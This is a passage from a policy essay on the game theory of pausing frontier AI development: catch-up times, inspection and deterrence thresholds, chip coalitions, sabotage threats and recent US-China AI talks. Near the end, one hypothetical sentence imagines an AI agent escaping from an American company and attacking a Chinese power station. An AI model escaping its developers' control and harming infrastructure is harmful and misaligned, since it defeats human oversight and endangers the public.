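In the simplest version of the model, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount a each month, and diffusion closes a share k of the remaining gap. If the gap is G when the leader halts, the follower catches up after ln(1 + kG/a)/k months. With a gap of 100 units, own research of 3.4 units a month and diffusion of 13.3% a month, that takes about 12 months. The follower starts out gaining about 17 units a month, which would close the gap in six months if it continued, but after six months it is gaining only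 7.5 a month and 31 units remain.

A leader that pauses alone for longer than 12 months therefore loses its lead. It could keep the lead by slowing down instead. In the example, spending about 0.9% of its compute on capability research is enough, compared with 50% at full speed. But the gap would still narrow, leaving less time to respond later. A government can also make a longer pause possible by slowing the follower. Halving the rate of diffusion, for instance through better security against theft, extends the limit from 12 months to 14.9, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip restrictions might, extends it to 13.3. Gan does not estimate what either measure would cost.

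A joint pause can last longer than one by the leader alone because neither side gains on the other. Gan puts the chance of a global catastrophe at 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both do. The follower's restraint therefore makes little difference in the first year, but it allows the pause to continue. Extending the joint pause to 24 months cuts the risk to 7%, and extending it to 36 months cuts it to 2.3%.

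These figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when the first one finishes developing its AI, perhaps because it stops the other. If the second country continues until its own AI surpasses human scientists, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe. Almost all of the pause's benefit depends on what the first country does once it finishes.

### The price of deterrence

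Each country in Gan's game values survival at 1 and full strategic control at another 4. They share control equally unless one of them breaks out and the other doesn't respond. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both pause, each has a 90% chance of getting 3 (1 for survival and 2 for half the control), minus 0.2, so its expected payoff is 2.5.

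| One country's payoff | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | R = 2.5 | S = 0.6 |
| Advances | T = 3.2 | P = 1.0 |

This model treats the pause as a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation is harder to sustain than in the assurance game some writers use to describe the race. An agreement needs inspectors who can detect a breakout early enough for the other country to resume development, after which both countries get the race payoff of 1.0.

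Let q be the chance of discovery in time. A country that cheats on a compliant rival expects 1.0q + 3.2(1 − q), and it complies if that is no more than 2.5. This requires

q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.7/2.2,

or about 32%. A cheat that escapes discovery gains 0.7 compared with complying, while one that inspectors catch loses 1.5, so a one-in-three chance of being caught is enough to make cheating a bad bet.

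Discoveries come at random, at an average rate of m a month while a breakout is under way. If the response window is w months, the chance of at least one discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw), so deterrence requires

m ≥ ln[(T − P)/(R − P)]/w = 0.383/w.

With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout.

Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, and either country would refuse an agreement that left it with less than the 1.0 it gets from racing. So the payoff under the agreement, 2.5 − 27m, must also be at least 1.0, which limits m to 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 6.9 months.

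If monitoring were just strong enough to deter a breakout, a government that attempted one anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Such monitoring works on governments that weigh the odds as they do in the model, but protects poorly against one that miscalculates. Holding the success rate to 10% would take 0.19 discoveries a month at the start, more than three times what either country would pay for. Even with the most monitoring they would pay for, 51% of breakouts would succeed. If a government valued an unanswered breakout at more than about 3.9 instead of 3.2, no monitoring that both would pay for could deter it, even on the first day.

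### Why the window shrinks

During the pause neither country improves its AI, but both keep adding computing power, which they can use to serve customers and do safety research. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. A breakout that begins later therefore moves faster, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

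| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Discoveries a month needed to deter it | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from the pause. A treaty with a fixed deadline for detection would fail sooner. If it gave inspectors ten months, which is quick enough at the start, a follower that cheated at month 12 would have overtaken the leader by the time inspectors caught it.

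The date depends heavily on the inputs.

| Change to the example | Last month at which both would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs one month to resume development | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
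| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress, not 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower keeps pace by its own research alone | Never starts |
| Equal rivals, where a breakout must gain 12 months of progress to be decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals, where six months is decisive | Never starts |

If monitoring costs half as much, the limit is set by the length of the pause, which Gan puts at 36 months. A rival that started cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader resumed on schedule.

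Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer. In Gan's simulation, it lowers the risk of a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Cutting the game's 10% risk by the same proportion raises the payoff from cooperating to 2.6. Each side then has less to gain by cheating and more reason to monitor, so a window of 5.4 months is enough. Some of the benefit would remain even if checking the safety research raised the cost of monitoring by a quarter.

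Similar rivals have less time because a follower that relies on its own research does not slow down as it closes the gap. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These two could not start an agreement at the baseline cost, but they could at half that cost. If two countries have equally capable AI, one that cheats is ahead immediately. The other has time to respond only if the cheater needs a larger lead to gain a decisive advantage.

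The leader might cheat too. The main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader breaks out, even though the leader's compute is also growing. If a breakout instead becomes decisive once the leader has made 12 months of full-speed progress, the follower's time to respond shrinks faster than the leader's, and the pause lasts only until month 12.4.

### When the threat to resume is empty

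All of this relies on reciprocal enforcement. A country that discovers a breakout must prefer resuming development to staying paused. In the example it does, because resuming gives it a payoff of 1.0 and staying paused gives it 0.6. By resuming, it recovers its share of control, which is worth more than the extra development cost and risk to its survival.

The threat stops deterring a breakout when a race is too dangerous. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, once the chance of catastrophe in a race passes 53%, a country does better to let its rival break out than to race. Game theorists call this game chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A government that expects its rival to back down can break out without fearing a race, however good the inspections are. To deter it, the rival would need another response it was willing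 to carry out, such as sanctions.

Gan's own scenario has this problem. The simulation puts the danger of a race at 80%, and the game uses milder risks. With the simulation's risks, the leader would rather wait than resume racing until month 6.1, when safety research has made a race survivable enough. The pause then holds until month 10.4 at the baseline cost of monitoring. Lower risk makes the threat to resume racing credible from the start but leaves less to gain from the pause. If a race carries a 28% risk, the agreement lasts until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

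Greater danger therefore doesn't always strengthen an agreement, though the one-decision model of the race might suggest that it does. It removes the temptation to cheat only if a country that breaks out alone also faces it. If a lone breakout carried a risk above 34% instead of 20%, it would be worth less than cooperating, and neither country would need to retaliate. An agreement is weakest when racing is very dangerous but cheating on a paused rival seems fairly safe.

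### Domestic rules that can backfire

Gan also tested what happens when the leader restrains its own companies while the follower races, using rules that the AI Futures Project had proposed in August 2026. One is a ceiling on the monthly risk that developers may run. Another is a lag, which lets companies use an AI in their research only some months, perhaps nine, after it finished training. If the follower is left out, the ceiling lowers the risk posed by the leader's AI from 75% to 65%, and the lag lowers it to 68%. But when the follower races, the ceiling raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 97%, and the lag raises it to 87%.

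Both rules slow the leader most when its AI is already very capable. This gives the less cautious follower time to reach the same dangerous level. A rule that limits capability research to 5% of compute, reserving the rest for customers and safety research, spreads the delay over the whole period and cuts global risk to 41%.

The AI Futures Project preferred the risk ceiling because it slows development late, when extra time is most valuable. It also proposed relaxing the ceiling if China accelerated, whereas the ceiling in Gan's simulation responds only to the leader's own risk. Gan's result is a good argument against a ceiling that ignores the rival, but a weaker one against ceilings in general, because it too depends on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is 99% with the ceiling or with no rule,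 97% with the lag and 86% with the 5% limit.

### How far to trust the model

The paper is a new preprint. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, then checked the output. A reader can confirm the two bounds on monitoring with a calculator, but would have to rerun the simulation to check the catch-up times.

The model's payoffs are assumptions, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values given to survival and control. The price of monitoring is just as arbitrary, and it looks high. At the start of the pause, each country spends 0.86 on monitoring, more than the 0.8 it would spend on developing AI. At a tenth of the price, the pause would need a response window of only about three weeks. So month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. With other inputs, though, a fixed gap in capability can still hide a shrinking response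 window.

Whether the window matters depends on what counts as losing. In the game, a country loses once its rival passes the level at which the country paused. But in the simulation, a follower that breaks the pause on the first day and meets no response for 36 months still doesn't finish first. Once ahead, it has nothing left to copy and works at about 13% of the speed the leader would reach with the same AI, so the leader resumes on schedule and wins at month 39.6. The window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example if a country could use it to attack.

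Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium after both governments have signed the agreement and paid for the inspectors, because each does better by cheating if it expects the other to cheat. Monitoring makes compliance a reasonable choice for a government that trusts its rival to comply, but that trust has to come from something other than monitoring.

The game also leaves out endings that both sides can foresee. In the game, cooperation is worth the same at every review, but a government at month 18 might expect the pause to collapse a month later. The pause would then be worth less to that government, so the agreement could fail earlier. Gan notes that repeated renewals might instead help, because governments that expect to keep dealing with each other have more to lose. The game also excludes false alarms, which real inspectors can raise and which could restart a race between two countries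 that were both complying.

The most serious omission is the effect of openness on a country's security, since Gan counts only the resources that monitoring consumes. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) includes that effect but treats the inspection budget as negligible next to the cost of arming. In its model, monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating but not so much that the inspecting state gains by exploiting what it learns. Without this trade-off, a deal is always possible, however tempting cheating is and however slow the response, because enough openness would expose a cheating state immediately and leave it no better off than without a deal.

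Coe and Vaynman found the trade-off in three periods whose arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that could reveal its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without inspections. The most successful agreement of that time covered only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements covered arms that each superpower could monitor without the other's cooperation.

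Data centres are large and fairly few, which makes them easier to inspect than many weapons. But Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off between transparency and security to be worse where a site holds other secrets, or where permitted work resembles forbidden work. Both are true of a data centre that serves companies and an army. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, lists this trade-off among the challenges of verifying AI agreements.

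A rough way to add it to Gan's game is to assume that each country loses some security by accepting inspections. A loss of 0.3, a fifth of what the country gains from the pause, raises the window needed from 6.9 to 8.6 months, so the pause lasts only until about month 12. A loss above 0.64 prevents the pause from starting. The true effect could be larger, because a shrinking window requires more intrusive inspections later in the pause, when each would reveal more.

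### A five-year pause

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a much longer pause, which the group calls Plan A and recommends but does not predict. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. That five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months that both countries would keep to a pause in Gan's main example. The comparison is inexact because Gan freezes the leader at the start of the dangerous period, while Plan A pauses at roughly the level where Gan's model ends.

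Plan A would also make the rivals more alike. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that developers should publish nearly everything about their research and that other companies and countries should catch up with the frontier. This may prevent a dangerous concentration of power, but in Gan's model it removes the head start that gives a country time to respond. If 12 months of progress is again decisive and a cheat can use all of its compute, Gan's formula for equal rivals gives a window of about 16 days after five years.

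The plan's main answer is that a secret project could not use all of it. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the plan, reports an estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The rest might go into a covert project, which would need "north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's assumptions give a similar result, since research with 1.5% of a country's compute would run at about 12% of full speed. If the hidden stock never grew, a secret project would take almost 12 years to match the first 12 months of progress at full speed, no matter when it started.

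So in Gan's model, the window for a secret breakout stops shrinking if inspectors keep new chips out of hidden sites. If the hidden stock instead stayed at 1.5% of the growing total, the window would fall to four months by the end of the fifth year. With Gan's payoffs and monitoring costs, the agreement would fail at about month 49. These calculations leave out better algorithms, which a covert project could copy from the research published under Plan A.

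Plan A also assumes much cheaper monitoring than Gan does. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Those figures cover only the sites inspectors know about. Finding the others, and persuading both governments to accept the exposure that inspections bring, could cost far more.

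Kokotajlo and his colleagues don't expect the agreement in Plan A to last indefinitely. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the START nuclear treaties held for decades before lapsing in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Yet the plan would allow the pause to continue past 2040 if researchers had not yet learned to make more powerful AI safe. Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%.

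A government could also cheat openly, by expelling the inspectors and turning all of its data centres to research. Its rival would know at once, but if it needed a month to restart its own research, a window of 16 days would be too short. Kokotajlo expects the compute available after a breakdown to be ten or even a hundred times what it was before the deal, so he wants the data centres built under the deal to be destroyed if it collapses. That would return both sides to roughly the computing power they started with and give each more time to respond. But a government that had just broken the agreement would want to keep those data centres, so the means of destroying them would have to work quickly and without its consent.

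## Who can hold states to an agreement when no authority stands above them?

A national government can make companies follow its rules, but no world authority can make a government give up its data centres after it breaks an agreement. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, discusses this gap in an essay on restraining AI development. He isn't sure the world should create such an authority, because a body with a monopoly on force everywhere could itself be dangerous. States therefore have to hold each other to their agreements. They can reward a rival for holding back, cut trade with countries that refuse to join, deny them chips, or threaten to sabotage their projects.

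### Rewarding a rival with technology

Stafford and Trager propose a bargain that relies on rewards, in which a leader shares some of its discoveries and a laggard gives up the most dangerous research. In their model, two states build up knowledge of ordinary AI one discovery at a time. Research lowers a state's payoff by 1 per period, sometimes yields a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. A discovery benefits only the state that has it, and if both have it, they split the benefit. Eventually one state reaches transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race and brings the winner a lasting gain and the loser a lasting loss. Neither knows how many discoveries that will take.

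Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Whenever it discovers something, it hands the laggard an older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts its own research, both race from then on. The laggard gets a steady supply of technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's accidents. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and both suffer fewer accidents.

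Cash payments from the leader to a laggard can fail because they let the gap between them grow. Suppose a laggard ten discoveries behind would give up the race anyway. The leader would stop paying once the gap reached ten, so the laggard would do better to start racing at nine. A leader that foresaw this would stop paying at eight, and so on back to the start. Stafford and Trager find that deals collapse in this way when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off. When discoveries are rare, the payments may last long enough to satisfy the laggard. In some cases, payments work where sharing does not.

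An agreement to share discoveries can also fail, because a laggard close behind is tempted to race and a leader far ahead is tempted to stop sharing. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, each discovery brings a total benefit of 0.9 per period, and accidents from one state's research reduce each state's payoff by 0.25 per period on average. A state doing research has a 40% chance of a discovery each period, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. The agreement holds only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader prefers not to share.

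A leader that is far ahead gains if it stops sharing, according to a rough calculation from these figures and the example's discount factor of 0.95. If it withholds one discovery, it receives the whole 0.9 instead of half, an extra 0.45 per period, or 9 in total after discounting. The laggard then starts its own research, but the extra accidents reduce the leader's payoff by only about 2.8 before the race ends. Such a leader will share only if it has a real chance of losing the race.

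Higher stakes can therefore make the bargain easier to sustain. In the example, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. If the loser lost only 1, the leader would not share, whatever the size of its lead, because the possible loss would be too small to make sharing worthwhile. The result also depends on how profitable ordinary AI is. If each discovery earned much less, a laggard far enough behind would drop out on its own, so a wide gap would prevent a race.

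Neither state needs to monitor the other perfectly. A laggard that does research in secret has to fund it, can't openly use the results, and may expose itself by causing an accident. If it kept to the agreement, it could get the leader's older discoveries for free. Secret research may therefore not be worthwhile if transformative AI is many discoveries away. If the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, the two can agree on one transfer every few periods. But a leader that has had a run of bad luck may have nothing to share, and the laggard can't distinguish this from cheating, so the agreement can collapse even if neither state broke it.

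Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to forbid the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between nuclear powers and everyone else. They had some leverage because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of them could develop nuclear weapons within a decade. The superpowers revised the text. The version the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968 had two more articles on peaceful nuclear technology, including a promise of "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information.

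This history fits the model's middle gap, since these states were close enough to the bomb to worry the superpowers but far enough from it to want help. It is weaker evidence that the help caused their restraint, because a state that will get help whether or not it holds back has no reason to hold back in order to get it. The historian Dane Swango argues that the United States had not committed to helping states that renounced the bomb, and that it shared nuclear technology with some states outside the treaty. Most major suppliers began to require membership of non-proliferation agreements only after India's nuclear explosion in 1974. Some studies found that states receiving civilian help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, although one of these also found that joining the treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons programme.

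The bargain also differs from a pause, because the leader keeps working towards transformative AI. If the danger comes from whichever system is first, removing one of two builders reduces the pressure to rush but does not remove the danger. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that a complete ban may be better for the most dangerous technologies. They also note that small states under a great power's nuclear protection will accept risks in giving up a technology that a great power would not. China has no such protector, and under the bargain it would have to accept second place permanently.

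### Making it costly to stay out

When many countries are involved, each may prefer to stay out of an agreement and benefit from the others' restraint. Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) found that a treaty with no outside enforcer can attract many members only when cooperation would achieve little more than countries achieve alone.

The next table illustrates the result with invented numbers. Each of 100 countries can cut its pollution at a cost of 10, and each cut benefits all 100 countries equally. Treaty members decide together and cut only if they gain as a group.

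| Benefit of one cut to each country | Members of a stable treaty | Gain per country if all 100 cut | Gain per member under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 290 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 80 | 0.8 |
| 0.11 | 91 | 1 | 0.01 |

If each cut is worth 3 to every country, four members gain 12 each at a cost of 10. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop cutting because they would gain only 9 each, and the country that left loses its net gain of 2. But a fifth member would do better to leave, because the other four would keep cutting and it would save 10 while losing only 3. The treaty therefore stays at four members, although every country would have a net gain of 290 if all of them cut.

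The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, escaped this trap, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. Barrett credited much of its success to its ban on trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty. In the first row of the table, suppose a country outside the treaty also loses 0.1 in trade for each member. Joining still means a net loss of 7, but once at least 71 other countries belong, staying out means a larger one. If members also lose 0.1 for each country they stop trading with, the threshold rises to 85. The restrictions turn the decision to join into an assurance game, in which every country wants to join once enough others have, and none wants to before then.

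Countries still need confidence that enough others will join. The Protocol provided some by taking effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. According to Barrett, the threat to restrict trade was also believable, because open trade with outsiders would have let production move to countries without the rules. Countries had other inducements too, as richer members helped pay poorer members' costs from 1990 and industry found substitutes for many of the chemicals.

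Access to AI chips could play a similar role. A country without chips loses business and becomes less able to train a dangerous model, so members have their own reasons to cut off a country that breaks the agreement. But exclusion encourages a country to make its own chips, and the threat weakens as the country succeeds. Suppose restraint costs a country 10 a year and access to foreign chips is worth 15. If domestic production replaces a fifth of the original need each year, access is worth 12 after one year and 9 after two, so the country is then better off leaving the agreement.

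The threat also works only if access depends on restraint. At present the United States decides whether to let China have chips mainly to protect its own lead. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that in November 2026 Trump suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. China would then get the chips without limiting its AI development. The threat would also give China no reason to hold back if China expected Washington to refuse the chips whatever it did.

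### A coalition that controls the chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team has drafted a treaty that would cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP. The team argues that such an agreement can work before every country has joined, as long as the members are the countries that make advanced chips and those that already hold most of them, including the United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Other countries could neither buy the best chips nor make them. Their existing chips would wear out, and inspectors would check that these countries were not renting computing power in member countries.

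Some of the plan's rules would apply to people instead of chips. Members would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, host, teach or otherwise help banned research anywhere, and would pay for former AI developers to move into safer work. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, and richer members would share the cost of monitoring. Countries outside it would face import bans on their AI services. If one of them appeared to be building superintelligence, the coalition would move from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling its hardware. A member that wanted to leave would have 12 months to help neutralize its large clusters.

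The import bans would protect members' companies as well as put pressure on outsiders. Without them, companies outside the coalition could undercut members' companies by spending less on safety, and members' companies would then press their governments to leave. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue more generally that enforceable agreements can turn caution into a competitive advantage, provided that violating an agreement costs more than obeying it. Suppose precautions cost a company $2 billion a year. A rival that skips them saves $2 billion, but if it is therefore shut out of markets that earn it $5 billion a year, the careful company comes out $3 billion ahead.

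Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the effect in a series of payoff tables. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing describe, in which each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They lower the payoff when both race to 1 because racing is dangerous even for the winner, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because winning may not bring complete dominance. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation reduces the risks further. In the resulting assurance game, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than one third. If the payoff for mutual restraint had stayed at 3, the state would have needed certainty. The case for holding back therefore depends on how much cooperation raises that payoff, and they warn against putting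 much weight on the exact numbers. They also concede that few concrete proposals exist for enforcing an agreement against a major power, and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point.

The MIRI team describes several ways that non-signatories could undermine the coalition. A member could move its secret research to a non-signatory. Researchers could also emigrate to one, and because so few people can advance the frontier, even a handful might matter. Each non-signatory therefore needs monitoring, which is expensive for the first members.

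The coalition also cannot safely leave many chips outside the agreement. A country with 1% of the world's roughly 20 million frontier chips, at the speed assumed in the earlier examples, could reach the draft treaty's cap in three and a half hours and perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about five months. Waiting for its chips to wear out wouldn't help much. If a tenth failed each year, 59% would remain after five years, but if training efficiency kept improving threefold a year, those chips could do the equivalent of more than 140 times the original work. The MIRI team counts on research restrictions to slow this progress, but the country's capacity would shrink only if they held efficiency gains below about 11% a year.

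The team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how countries can respond when a state seeks a forbidden technology, but these precedents also show the limits of pressure. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. The world has lived with that failure, but it might not survive a similar one with superintelligence if the technology is as dangerous as the team believes. The coalition would therefore need force as its final safeguard.

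A government may also sign an agreement in good faith but fail to control its own officials. Local authorities that depend on a data centre for jobs and tax revenue have a reason to protect it from inspectors. When China began a national campaign against air pollution in 2013, some local governments under-reported emissions and interfered with monitoring equipment, and compliance improved after Beijing sent its own inspection teams. In the United States, the agency that polices chip exports has lacked the resources to stop smuggling. A treaty that relies on domestic regulators therefore needs a way to check the regulators as well as the companies. China already admits international inspectors to some civilian nuclear sites, which suggests it might accept limited checks of this kind.

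The coalition argument is least persuasive when applied to the coalition's own founders. The United States and China could together deny chips to almost anyone else, but neither could easily deny them to the other if both made their own. Carlsmith also worries that international restraint tends to concentrate power over AI. If the coalition succeeded, two governments would hold a great deal of that power because they would decide who could use advanced computing.

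### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed another way to restrain a great power. They argued that if one state tried to achieve dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that the threat of sabotage would deter it from trying. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. A rival would begin with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

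This is reciprocal enforcement without a prior agreement. It also avoids a weakness of the threat to resume development, because a state that thinks racing is too dangerous can attack the other side's project without building anything itself. But the attack has to be worth the risk of war. Suppose a state would lose 5 if its rival's project succeeded and 20 in a war. The next table compares the losses it could expect to prevent and to suffer by attacking. All the numbers are invented.

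| Attack | Chance of stopping the project | Chance of war | Expected loss avoided | Expected cost of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on a known project | 60% | 10% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| The same, but the attacker is only 50% sure it has the right site | 30% | 10% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Cyberattack on a well-defended project | 30% | 10% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Missile strike on a known project | 90% | 40% | 4.5 | 8.0 |

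Only the cyberattack on a known project is worthwhile, so it is the only believable threat. The attacker would have to be at least two thirds sure it had the right target.

Detection is difficult because not all progress happens in large data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that improvements in algorithms and chips do not depend on any one site, and that developers may learn to spread training over many sites. They conclude that sabotage could slow AI development temporarily but probably could not stop it permanently. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, similarly delayed the programme without ending it.

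The states would also need to know what provokes an attack. A nuclear launch is a single, unmistakable event, but a bid for AI dominance may consist of many training runs, each a little larger or more capable than the last. A government could cross its rival's red line without realizing it, or approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. The line may also have to move as AI improves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the threat deters only governments that believe it. A leader who thinks advanced AI is an ordinary commercial product will not expect anyone to risk war over it.

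Better defences make escalation more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even well-resourced states have rarely caused severe, targeted damage with cyberattacks, and AI systems may soon help developers find and fix their own security weaknesses. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only threat left. A state that wrongly believed a data centre housed its rival's most advanced project might then attack it and start a nuclear crisis.

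Greater fear makes the threat more believable but also makes such mistakes more likely. If the state in the example expected to lose 50 instead of 5, even the missile strike would be worthwhile. But a cyberattack would then be worthwhile whenever the state was more than about 7% sure its target was guilty, so most of its attacks might hit innocent sites.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied to the proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less dismissive. They cannot say whether deterrence would increase the risk of nuclear war more than an open race would. They are also unsure how deterrence would affect the safety of AI systems. It might give researchers more time to make AI safe, but it might also lead governments to train AI systems to watch and attack their rivals. They firmly recommend cooperation and leave open whether states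 should pursue deterrence too.

An agreement could address some of the weaknesses of sabotage by defining the red line and giving inspectors access. A government would then know when it was breaking the rules, and its rival would be less likely to attack the wrong site. Carlsmith suggests that states could also cooperate to build data centres that are vulnerable to attack if cooperation breaks down. This would make it easier to respond to a breach without a large military strike, but terrorists or other states might exploit the same vulnerability.

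### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have so far committed to much less. On 25 September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, using President Trump's preferred name for AI. According to both sides' descriptions, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the governments would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Washington said the next exchange would take place by November, while Beijing said it would take place in November.

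That exchange was the only part with a deadline before December 2026. The announcement gave no date for the incident channel, and its AI terms did not limit development or provide for inspections or penalties.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week to advance the dialogue. At that meeting, on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). At the regional summit where they met, Trump said the United States opposed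 "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed on something more specific, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

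The incident channel, which lets rival governments warn each other about AI incidents, should need little enforcement. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese power station, both governments would want Beijing to know that it was an accident. This is what Stein called a dilemma of common aversions, since both want to avoid a war that neither intended. A government might still hesitate to report an incident that revealed how capable its systems were or how poorly it controlled them, and the channel carries no penalty for staying silent.

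The military understanding would be harder to keep. Commanders have their own reasons to want control over their weapons, but removing people from a decision can save time, and the other side can't easily see whether a person made it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. He warned that unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendation. A person who approves every recommendation within seconds would satisfy the understanding as Bessent described it.

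The two countries continued to compete over chips. Head Topics reports that Beijing warned of countermeasures against a rule on remote access that Washington had announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, shortly before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.
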